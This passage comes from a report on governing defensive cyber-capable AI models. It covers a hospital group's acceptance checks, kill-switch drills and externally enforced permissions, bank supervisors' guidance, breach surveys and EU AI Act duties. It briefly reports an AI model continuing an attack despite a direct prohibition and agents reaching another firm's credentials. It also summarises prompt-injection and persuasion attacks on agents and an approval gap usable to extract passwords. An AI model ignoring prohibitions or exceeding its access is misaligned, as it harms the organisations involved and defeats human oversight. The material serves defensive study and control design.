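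For the data check, the group needs to know exactly what leaves its network when the model runs. Kale wants the vendor to supply a diagram showing what data it receives, where it processes and stores that data, how long it keeps it, and who can read it. The group also has to inspect the booking website's code, which contains no patient records but may contain passwords that developers left there. It removes any it finds before the first scan.

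Logs are harder because they can contain patient numbers. If 60 of 2,000 sampled lines contain one, a system that writes five million lines a day would send the vendor about 150,000 such lines. The group has to strip out the patient numbers first, and its lawyers have to confirm that the contract covers whatever remains. The model's findings also need protection, because a list of unrepaired flaws would save an intruder a lot of work.

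Containment means being able to cut off the model and preserve the evidence within a set time. Kale wants a working kill switch for credentials, API access and network connections before the pilot starts, and wants staff to rehearse using it. He considers a plan inadequate if shutting off the model requires several teams, a support ticket and a meeting. An agent that takes one action a second would take 600 actions during a ten-minute shutdown and 7,200 during a two-hour one. A timed drill is the best evidence for this check. The group should also keep its records of prompts, answers and tool use where the model cannot alter them.

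Switching off one agent may not stop work it has delegated to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on agents' permissions, points out that those agents can carry on after the first one changes its plan. The drill should therefore end with a search for anything still running or waiting in a queue.

The accountability check requires one named person who can pause or end the model's access without convening a committee. That person is also responsible for the scope of access, the monitoring, the limits on sharing data and the incident process. The hospital group gives this role to its head of security. A signed appointment is some evidence that the check is met, but a drill in which the head of security gives the order and the technicians carry it out is better evidence.

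### Observe, analyse, recommend, act

Kale's remaining check, capability, separates what a model knows from what it can do. He sorts a model's work into four levels.

| Level | Example at the hospitals | Main risk | Kale's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read a copy of the booking website's code | Data exposure | A defined limit on the data |
| Analyse | Look for flaws in that copy, or for intruders in exported logs | Data exposure | A defined limit on the data |
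| Recommend | Draft a patch or a new alert rule | Staff follow bad advice | A person validates it before it goes live |
| Act | Install the patch, change a setting, query live systems | Damage to working systems | Sign-off, logging and a plan for undoing each action |

The level of a task depends partly on how the group sets it up. Kale counts querying live telemetry, the data that running systems report about themselves, as acting. If the group instead exports a copy of its logs every hour and lets the model read only that copy, the same work counts as analysis, but the model may detect an intruder up to an hour late.

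A model passes the capability check if it only observes and analyses unless an external policy system approves further action. The people who validate its recommendations also need enough time to review them. If the model drafts 300 patches a month and an engineer spends 20 minutes on each, the reviews take 100 hours. An engineer who has only ten hours will approve most of the patches unread, so the model will in effect be acting without human review.

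### Why permission belongs outside the model

"The model should not decide its own authority," Kale wrote. Suppose the hospitals' model tries to restart the server that delivers laboratory results. If the only safeguard is an instruction never to restart clinical servers, the decision stays with the model, which may misread the instruction or find a reason to ignore it. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack even after a direct prohibition. A fixed rule in separate software checks the request against a list of servers and blocks it, whatever the model's reasoning.

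In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities argue that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and that every request must pass through a checkpoint the model can't bypass. In one of their examples, Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it mistakenly allowed one common network command without approval, which an attacker could use to extract passwords.

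*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of rules enforced from outside a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. Before reading the US drug regulator's label data, an agent had to get approval and be working for an authorised user. Enforcement cut the number of unauthorised queries across 15 runs from 40 to zero, and the agents still got all 15 answers right. A blocked agent received an explanation, asked for approval and tried again, which raised the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

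Rules can do more than add an eight-second delay: they can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. The same researchers tested rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. With only a basic defence, the agent completed 83.7% of its ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. The researchers' own rules cut the attack success rate to 0.9%, but the agent completed only 62.5% of its tasks. A stricter set, which blocked important actions once the agent had read anything untrusted, cut the attack success rate to 0.6%, but the agent completed only a third of its tasks. The hospitals would face the same trade-off when an agent reads logs, because an intruder can plant text in them.

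*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a more dramatic result, though it is weaker evidence. In a public contest, players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under loose rules and in none of 879 under strict ones. But the strict rules gave the agent no powers and a spending limit of zero, the players chose which level to attempt, and Uchibeke founded the company that makes the software. The contest shows that persuading the model doesn't defeat a rule, but it is little evidence that rules allowing useful work would hold up as well.

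Uchibeke also acknowledges that rules applied to one action at a time can miss a harmful series of actions. The hospitals' rules might allow the model to restart any one of three servers that support the emergency department, but restarting all three in the same hour would leave the department without any. The checking software must therefore remember earlier actions.

The organisation also has to decide who writes the rules. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, 2026) proposes that the owner of the data set the maximum permission, which the rules for a particular agent can narrow but never widen. At the hospitals, the records department could forbid access to patients' names, and the security team could not restore it later for convenience. This doesn't guarantee secrecy, because in Millstone's tests four answers reconstructed an exact protected value that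 the agent had never received.

### Which uses pass

The hospital group applies the checks to each use separately, because a single decision on the whole model would either block the harmless scan or allow the risky patching.

| Check | Scan its own code | Read logs | Apply patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Pass, after replacing the shared account | Pass, after the same change | Pass, after the same change |
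| Data | Pass, after removing passwords | Fail, until software strips patient numbers | Pass, if the model gets no patient data |
| Capability | Pass | Pass, on hourly copies | Fail: no outside rules yet |
| Containment | Pass: the drill took ten minutes | Pass | Fail: no tested way to undo a bad patch |
| Accountability | Pass | Pass | Pass, but wards must agree the timing |
| Decision | Connect | Connect once the filter works | Do not connect |

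Patching can start in a narrower form. The model drafts a patch, an engineer reviews it, and the group's existing deployment software installs it on a test system and then on one live server. This keeps the model at the recommend level. After some months without trouble, the group might let the model start installations on the booking website's servers, where a failure would inconvenience patients but not delay a blood result. Before doing so, the group would need outside rules that work and a tested way to restore the old version.

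Approvals also become outdated. An engineer who approves a patch for a spare server on Monday may not know that a ward will be using the server by Friday. Zhou and Zhang recommend reassessing permission as the work and its conditions change, so the deployment software should check again just before it installs anything. In *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), Sean Kelly, chief medical and growth officer at the security company Imprivata, suggested a related time limit on the credentials that let an agent do a task.

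### Objections to the test

Kale offers a practitioner's opinion and no trial data. He gives no evidence that organisations using his five checks have fewer incidents, or that these are the right checks. A month earlier, John Waller also argued in SiliconANGLE's *AI constraints must come before deployment, not after* (2026) that organisations should put adequate limits in place before deploying AI. His agreement adds little support, since he works for a security services firm and has no trial data either.

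Other evidence supports parts of the test. Palumbo and colleagues measured the effect of outside rules, and AISI's July incident shows the harm that an open connection and late detection can do. Some checks also produce their own evidence, such as a drill that shows whether the hospital can cut the model off within ten minutes. The hospitals can record what each check finds, such as the shared account and the patient numbers, and revise any check that never finds a problem. This would be a modest trial, but it would be useful if other hospitals did the same and compared results.

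Dependence on the vendor is a more serious weakness. The group can't see who works for the vendor's contractors, and outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview in April through an Anthropic contractor. A customer that took Kale literally and insisted on tracing *all* routes could never honestly pass the distribution check. The big banks that helped design Anthropic's storage arrangements could press the company for detailed answers, but four hospitals probably could not.

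They can still decide what to send. If the answer about storage is vague, the group can withhold patient data and still submit the booking website's code, which would do less damage if it leaked. A workable check would require the group to trace every route it controls and get a contractual commitment from the vendor on the rest.

Many organisations also lack the staff to handle a model's findings. Chapman (2026), in *Who decides when a cyber AI tool is safe to deploy?*, argues that somebody still has to understand what the model finds, judge how serious it is and act quickly. He works for a training company, so he has an interest in making this argument, but the hundred hours of patch reviews support it. Bettelheim points out that rural hospitals with tight budgets and overworked staff may need AI most and could be especially vulnerable.

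A small hospital can stop at the analyse level, or buy a product that confines the model to scanning. It may also be able to use shared guidance and tools. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit standards body, has brought together nearly 100 health and industry leaders to write a risk assessment tool and playbooks by the end of 2026. A hospital with one security employee could adapt these far more easily than it could write its own.

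Kale's checks leave out the risk of refusing to connect. If the hospital refuses and does nothing else, the flaw in its booking website remains, and an attacker with a similar model could find it. Whoever makes the decision should also write down the alternative, such as paying an outside firm to test the website.

The single accountable owner can be a weak point. That person may be on holiday when an alert arrives, give in to pressure from executives, or be the dishonest employee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that administrators can set the rules too loosely. Kale wants one owner so that decisions are fast, but speed matters mainly for stopping the model. The hospitals can let anyone on the security rota stop it, require the owner's decision to restart it, and require a second signature from outside the security team to give it more power. An unnecessary stop would delay a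 code scan by a day, whereas a hasty extension of its power could give the model access to clinical servers.

### Checks for loss, refusal and unapproved tools

Kale's article appeared eight days before the US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His containment check prepares an organisation to cut off the model, but not to lose access to it without warning. Organisations could add a sixth check: "If the model became unavailable tonight, do we know which work would stop, and have we tested a replacement?"

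The evidence would be a list of tasks that depend on the model, with the results of running each on a substitute. The hospitals could postpone a code scan for a week, but not their search for intruders, so they should keep their older alert software running alongside the model. Finding a substitute should be possible. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), more than 100 security experts and leaders who objected to the order wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Many of them regularly used other models for security audits.

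An available model can also refuse the work, as Hugging Face found during its break-in. An ordinary code scan may never reveal this, because it contains little attack material. A seventh check could be: "Has the model analysed a past attack through our own account, and do we have another model for whatever it refused?" The hospitals would replay an old incident, with patient data removed, and record each refusal. They would then give the refused tasks to a model that they or a trusted partner can run without the vendor. If that model also fails, the group needs a contract with human investigators.

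Kale's checks all start with a model the organisation has chosen to connect, so they miss tools that employees adopt on their own. In a survey for Imprivata that Bettelheim cites, 72% of health leaders said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. He also describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which a meeting assistant joined a discussion among hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed details about seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. No attacker was involved, and even a perfect acceptance test of another model would not have prevented it.

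An eighth check could therefore be "Can we find other AI tools working with our data, and can staff get an approved one quickly?" Network records, expense claims and the list of applications with calendar access would provide much of the evidence. Approval speed matters because an engineer who waits three months for an approved tool is more likely to paste a log into a personal AI account.

### What one page of policy would say

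The hospital group could put the results of all eight checks on a single page, which staff are more likely to read than a long manual:

1. The head of security owns this policy, and a named deputy takes over when the head is away. Anyone on the security rota may stop the model. Only the owner or the deputy may restart it.
2. The employees listed below may use the model, through their own accounts. A contractor needs the owner's approval by name, which lasts 30 days.
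3. The model may read copies of code that we wrote, and hourly copies of security logs from which our software has removed patient numbers. Nobody may give it patient records or passwords.
4. The model may find flaws and draft patches. It may not install anything, change a setting or query live systems. Our access software enforces this.
5. An engineer reviews every patch, and the affected department agrees the time. Our deployment software tests the patch, installs it and keeps the previous version.
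6. We keep all prompts, answers and tool actions for a year, where neither the model nor its users can change them. Internal audit reviews any alert about the security team.
7. We can cut off the model within ten minutes. We practise this every three months, sometimes at night.
8. If the model is unavailable or refuses urgent work, we use the substitute named below. We test it every three months on an old incident.
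9. Staff may not put hospital information into other AI tools. Anyone may request a new tool and will get an answer within five working days.
10. Giving the model a new task or more authority requires a fresh set of checks and two signatures, one from outside the security team. We also repeat the checks every six months, and whenever the vendor changes the model or its terms.

Waller recommends measuring the gap between the controls an organisation prescribes and those it has put in place. For the hospitals, this could take an afternoon every few months. An auditor would compare the list of approved users with the accounts that can reach the model, look for patient numbers in a sample of the exported logs, and ask the person on duty to show how to switch the model off.

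## What organisations and their regulators have adopted

Finance has the fullest public record of how organisations control their own use of cyber-capable models. Supervisors in several countries wrote to banks about these models in 2026, and two British authorities published what firms had learned from using them for defence. Organisations in other industries can build a policy from general frameworks, but about two-thirds of the breached organisations in IBM's latest study had no finished policy.

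### The Bank of England's forum and the harness

In July 2026 the Bank of England set up a forum where Britain's most important banks and the companies that run its payment and settlement systems share their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence. According to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, also take part.

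One of the forum's articles, the Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, deals with harnesses, the tools, data, workflows and controls around a model that determine what it can see and do. Suppose a bank wants a model to look for flaws in its payment software. The model only reads and writes text. The harness gives it the code, runs the tests it specifies and sends the results to an engineer. If the harness provides no access to the live payment system, the model can't interrupt a payment, even if it gets the task badly wrong.

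The Bank lists eight kinds of control. The table gives them in the Bank's order, with invented examples from the payment scan.

| Control | At the bank | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case restrictions | The model may only look for flaws in payment code | A defensive tool turning into a general hacking tool |
| Controlled user access | Twelve named engineers can start a scan | Use by curious or dishonest staff |
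| Network isolation | The agent can reach the model and the test machines, but no public websites | Actions against outsiders, and leaks of code |
| Environment segregation | The agent works on a copy of the payment system | A failed test stopping real payments |
| Monitoring | Security staff get an alert if the agent opens other files | Misbehaviour that nobody notices for days |
| Approval workflows | An engineer approves each attempt to exploit a flaw | Risky steps that nobody has reviewed |
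| Rules of engagement | Written limits cover targets, methods and when to stop | A test that spreads beyond what its owner agreed |
| Limits on when and how access is granted | A login works for two hours and then expires | A stolen login that works for months |

The Bank says safeguards built into the model or its platform may be "only one part" of the design. A vendor can supply rough versions of some of these controls, but it doesn't know which machine holds the copy and which moves customers' money.

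The Bank did not issue the article as guidance, and the forum's articles create no new regulatory expectations. A bank that ignored all eight controls might still breach the resilience rules that already apply to it.

Firms also have to decide how much information about the organisation the harness gives the model. A map of which servers support which services helps the model distinguish a flaw that threatens salary payments from one that affects the canteen menu. The same map would be useful to an intruder who broke into the harness. The Bank leaves each firm to weigh this risk.

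Firms can build a harness themselves, buy one from a vendor, pay another company to run one, or assemble one from open-source parts. *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, a summary by the British law firm TLT, highlights the Bank's point that a separate coordinating layer can reduce dependence on one model or vendor. Such a layer would have helped firms in June, when Fable 5 became unavailable overnight, if they had already tested a second model.

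On 2 September, the day the harness article appeared, the FCA published *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a review of firms' experience. Firms told the FCA that the value they got depended less on the model than on the harness. This is the firms' own judgement, and the FCA gives no measurements and doesn't state how many firms took part. The firms were also judging how useful a model's findings are, but the choice of model matters a great deal for raw ability, as AISI's tests on a simulated company network showed.

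Firms also reported that models can combine several minor flaws into one serious route of attack. For example, one web page might reveal staff usernames, another might allow unlimited guesses at a password, and a third might show customer reports to anyone who has logged in. A bank that ranks flaws one at a time could leave all three until last. Some firms now rank flaws by the damage the whole route could do.

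A large volume of findings causes trouble even when most of them are wrong. Suppose a bank's scans produce 300 reports a week and its specialists dismiss 80% of them, leaving 60. If its engineers can repair 40 flaws a week, the backlog grows by 20 a week, or 520 in six months. The FCA therefore asks firms to consider two questions that vendor safeguards cannot resolve: where checking, repairing and testing will get stuck, and who is responsible for decisions about using the models.

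### What supervisors have asked of banks

The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury had already warned in a joint statement on 15 May that current models can do more than a skilled practitioner could, faster and more cheaply. They said firms should fix more flaws and fix them faster, manage weaknesses in suppliers' and open-source software, be able to recover quickly from an attack, and make sure their boards understand the risk.

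According to a footnote, the authorities did not intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie nevertheless saw a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing rules (*FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI*, 2026). The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), an industry group, was more specific in June, saying that firms may have to cut repair times from weeks to days, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

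Such non-binding documents can still affect what a firm has to do. The FCA plans to publish examples of good and poor AI practice later in 2026, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects these to influence what supervisors ask. Nikesh Shah, a compliance manager at TLT, warned that firms that ignore the September publications could be caught unprepared "when supervisory expectations harden".

The European Central Bank (ECB) went further and asked each bank it directly supervises for an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and dates. Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, made the request on 7 July in a letter to the banks' chief executives, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). In the short term, the plans had to cover internet-facing systems, faster patching, better detection and checks on suppliers. The ECB directly supervises 110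 banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

The letter is based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding EU regulation on financial firms' technology risks. The letter sets no penalty for a weak plan, but each bank's supervisors will discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk by five months to leave time for the work.

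Buch also reminded banks that they remain "fully accountable" for risks from outsourced technology services. A euro-area bank that buys access to a cyber model is therefore still accountable to its supervisor if the vendor's filter fails.

In May, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, acknowledged that euro-area banks had no access to Mythos, the model that had prompted the alarm, but told them this was "not an excuse for inaction". Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reports his remarks and adds that large American banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found.

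American supervisors have asked for less in writing. In April the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, 2026). The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

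The OCC and its fellow regulators planned to ask banks for information about their use of generative and agentic AI. In May, the OCC warned that AI was "significantly transforming" the cyber threats to banks. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes this warning as a sign of more guidance to come. Until that guidance is issued, an American bank has to work out from its general duties what controls a cyber model needs.

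The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued an advisory on 17 April, within days of the first Mythos release. It urged all financial institutions to strengthen their defences, according to Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026). Oh's *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (2026) reported that by early May MAS had met the heads of major institutions, and boards had been told to take responsibility for the risk themselves. In July, MAS and the country's banking association formed a taskforce that will write guidance on new controls, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS and ABS establish taskforce to strengthen cyber and technology resilience* (2026).

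Most of these documents are about attackers who use the models, so they are less useful to a bank that wants rules for its own model. The ECB asks only that banks assess the benefits and risks of AI-based scanning tools before deploying them, and maintain safeguards and human oversight. Singapore has gone into more detail. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes a handbook, written with leading financial institutions and published in March, that covers AI agents.

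The emphasis on attackers makes sense if supervisors expect vendors' restrictions to be temporary, since patching a payment system protects it from a known flaw whichever model an attacker uses. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, the MP who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, cites expert evidence that models' cyber abilities will spread, including through open-weight models with far weaker safeguards.

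### Frameworks for other organisations

The most detailed public advice on an organisation's own AI agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published it on 1 May, according to CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency and one of the six.

The agencies illustrate the problem using the example of an agent that installs patches on a company's devices. A dishonest employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to change files across the system and nobody has limited who may ask it for what. The vendor's filter would treat this as an ordinary maintenance request. Only the company knows that this employee has no authority over the logs and that deleting them would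 destroy evidence.

Several of the agencies' recommendations would stop this. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires and should not be able to alter logs, and a person should approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Other recommendations limit the damage when something goes wrong. Each agent should have its own identity, so that investigators can tell which one acted, and the organisation should refuse access to any agent missing from its register. Credentials should expire when the job is finished. Organisations should start with little autonomy and extend it gradually, be able to return to an earlier version, and name who is responsible for errors.

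The agencies' broadest rule, that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", is harder to follow because it would exclude much of the work for which banks want cyber models. Payment code is sensitive even if the agent reads only a copy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to write the rule, and it also takes part in the Bank of England's forum, where banks discuss using frontier models for defence. The rule is compatible with such use if a bank confines the model to analysis and lets people make the changes, but the agencies' non-binding advice includes no such exception.

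The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in 2023, is a voluntary and more general starting point. Under its four functions, an organisation governs its use of AI by assigning responsibility, maps where it uses AI and who could be harmed, measures the risks, and manages them in order of importance. Mapping matters most here because a vendor can't list the other companies' models that a customer uses, or the departments that depend on them.

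NIST is also adapting its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. The profile covers three overlapping areas: securing an organisation's AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A company that buys a cyber model for its security team has to deal with all three, but a vendor's misuse filter mainly addresses the third.

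NIST does not appear to have published a final version of its draft cybersecurity profile for AI. The profile is voluntary, but KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) suggests that regulators and others may use it as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care.

An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, but not against NIST's frameworks. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certificate shows that the organisation has a working process for managing AI, but a customer or regulator who wants to know whether a particular agent can access the payment system still has to ask, because the certificate doesn't show that.

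### How many organisations have a policy

IBM's annual breach-cost study gives the most detailed figures on uptake. IBM sponsors the study and analyses the data, which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects. IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025) covered 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one.

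The next edition covered 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, and the share without a finished policy rose to 68%. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) breaks down the change.

| Answer | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 41% | 35% |
| Policy in development | 22% | 33% |
| Policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
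| Governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| Governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

More organisations had at least started on a policy, but fewer had finished one. Since each edition studies different organisations, the figures don't show that any company abandoned its policy. Only 19% of the 2026 sample reported that their governance and security teams coordinated their work on AI. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) notes that this question was new that year.

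Enforcement is rarer than the table suggests, because IBM gave its 2025 audit figure as a share of the organisations that had a policy. About 13% of breached organisations (a third of 37%) both had a finished policy and regularly checked for AI tools that staff had adopted without permission. If the 2026 figure has the same basis, that share fell to about 9%. Over the same period, the proportion reporting security incidents that involved unapproved AI rose from 20% to 43%.

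Organisations also use AI unevenly for defence. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that half of the breached organisations used AI agents to hunt for threats or contain them, but only 18% used them to find and manage vulnerabilities, the task the Mythos models do best.

The timing limits what these figures can show about cyber-capable models. The breaches in the 2026 edition had all happened by February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before the supervisors' letters. Only a follow-up in May came later. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that 456 of the organisations replied and 356 of them had heard of models such as Mythos. Of those who had, 85% planned to spend more on security, but that is weak evidence that they will write or enforce a policy.

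### Why missing policies don't explain the breaches

IBM's study can't show that organisations were breached because they lacked a policy, or even that those without one were breached more often, since every organisation in it had been breached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 organisations and 1,000 are breached, of which 320 have a policy, the same share as in IBM's sample. If half of all organisations have a policy, 6.4% of those with one are breached, compared with 13.6% of the rest. If only 2,000 have a policy, the rates are 16% with one and 8.5% without.

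IBM's figures on access controls seem more persuasive because they allow a comparison within the sample. About 126 of the 602 organisations (21%) had an incident involving their own AI models or applications, and 92% of those organisations lacked proper access controls on their AI. Across the whole sample, 40% had access controls on AI. If both questions measured the same thing, about 10 of the 241 organisations with controls had an AI incident (4%), compared with about 116 of the 361 without them (32%).

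Part of this large difference may come from how people answer. A security manager who has lost data through an AI system is likely to decide that its controls were not "proper", while one whose AI was never attacked has no reason to doubt them. Organisations that control access to AI may also have larger security teams and better defences generally, which could explain some of the difference. It is clear how access controls could prevent losses, so a real effect is plausible, though it is probably smaller than eightfold.

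The same problem affects the study's cost figures. IBM stated that organisations using AI and automation in security had cut their breach costs by almost $2 million. ComplexDiscovery objected that the study does not account for how good those organisations' security already was. It also noted that IBM sells the kinds of product the findings favour, and that Ponemon's sample is not statistical and probably leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. The true share of breached organisations without a policy could therefore be higher than 68%, but the study's design provides no way to calculate the error.

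IBM found that organisations reported similar rates of AI security incidents whether they used open-source models or a vendor's, and concluded that how organisations manage AI matters more than where it comes from. That conclusion is reasonable for the incidents IBM counted, which were attacks on the organisations' own AI, often through connected software or badly configured cloud services. The finding doesn't show whether vendors' misuse filters work, because those filters exist mainly to stop customers from attacking other people.

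The existing direct tests, such as Palumbo and colleagues' trial of outside rules and AISI's replays of the July attack, each cover a single technical control. They don't show whether an organisation with a policy suffers fewer incidents than a similar one without. To find out, a large company could introduce a control in a random half of its departments and compare incidents between the two halves before extending it to the rest.

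The ECB could do something similar on a larger scale. It has asked 110 banks for plans with dates for each measure, and Buch promised to compare them and share the conclusions with the banks. DORA also requires banks to report major technology incidents. If the ECB compared when banks introduced each control with the incidents they later reported, it could learn much more about which controls work than from a survey of breached companies.

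## How the law divides duties between developer and deployer

A European bank that uses a cyber-capable model to find flaws in its payment software has many legal duties, but few of them come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act's heaviest duties apply to companies that develop the most capable models and to a list of high-risk uses, which excludes most defensive security work. The United States has no federal law that divides duties in this way. Courts in the EU and the United States have hardly begun to decide who is liable when a model, or somebody using one, breaks into another organisation's systems.

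### What the vendor owes

The EU AI Act defines a provider as one that develops a model or AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer as one that uses an AI system under its own authority (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, law firm Osborne Clarke's 2026 edition of the current text). Providers outside the EU have the same duties if they sell there, so the Act covers Anthropic and OpenAI.

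The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four duties of such a provider. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it. It must report any serious incident without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack.

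The Commission could use the duty to reduce risks to demand something like Fable's misuse filters, but Article 55 doesn't mention filters or verified access. Providers choose their own measures and can show that these are adequate by following a code of practice, or they can take a different approach and justify it to the Commission.

The reporting duty covers only serious incidents, meaning those that involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI's agents reached a few of Hugging Face's internal datasets and some credentials, which may not meet that definition. The voluntary code of practice also asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

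Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, model providers must give companies that build AI systems on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. This helps a security firm that builds a scanner on a model, and probably a bank that builds its own harness, but not a customer who only uses the finished scanner. Providers of open-weight models have the same duties if the model poses systemic risk. They can't monitor a model after people have downloaded it, so they have to reduce the risk before release.

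### What a deployer owes

Every deployer must "take measures to support" its staff's understanding of the AI they use, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Until July 2026, deployers had to ensure, as best they could, that staff understood it sufficiently. A bank could probably comply with the current rule by teaching its engineers what the model tends to get wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the demanding rules for deployers, which apply only to high-risk systems. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to carry it out, and keep logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Much of this resembles the one-page policy that the hypothetical hospital group could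 write for itself.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes marking exams, filtering job applications, and acting as a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include scanning a bank's code. Security work at a gas company is closer to a listed use, but recital 55, a non-binding guide to interpreting the Act, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A model that only looks for intruders on the company's network would therefore fall outside the list. If the company also let the model close valves to prevent a dangerous build-up of pressure, the system would probably count as high-risk.

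Even then, the duties would not apply until December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this summer's amendments postponed the start date for the listed uses from August 2026.

| Who | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
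| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Evaluate, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The same |
| Any deployer | Support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025; looser wording since July 2026 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system on the Act's list | Human oversight, monitoring, logs, suspension if there is a risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer of high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |
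| Financial firm under DORA | Manage technology and supplier risks, report major incidents | 17 January 2025 |
| Essential or important organisation under NIS2 | Manage cyber risks, report significant incidents | Set by national laws, due by October 2024 |

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can become subject to the much longer list of duties that providers of high-risk systems have. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The gas company would probably become a provider through such a change of purpose if it gave a general-purpose AI system control of the valves.

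The summer's amendments strengthened the original provider's duty to help in such cases. It has to share technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and ways it can fail, and give the new provider access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn the system into a high-risk one. A vendor could therefore avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms, and the gas company would have much less information to use in proving that the system was safe.

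An organisation can also become the provider of a model by retraining it, but under the Commission's guidelines this applies only to very large changes. The indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a security team would use to adapt an open-weight model to its own logs.

### Duties that don't depend on the vendor

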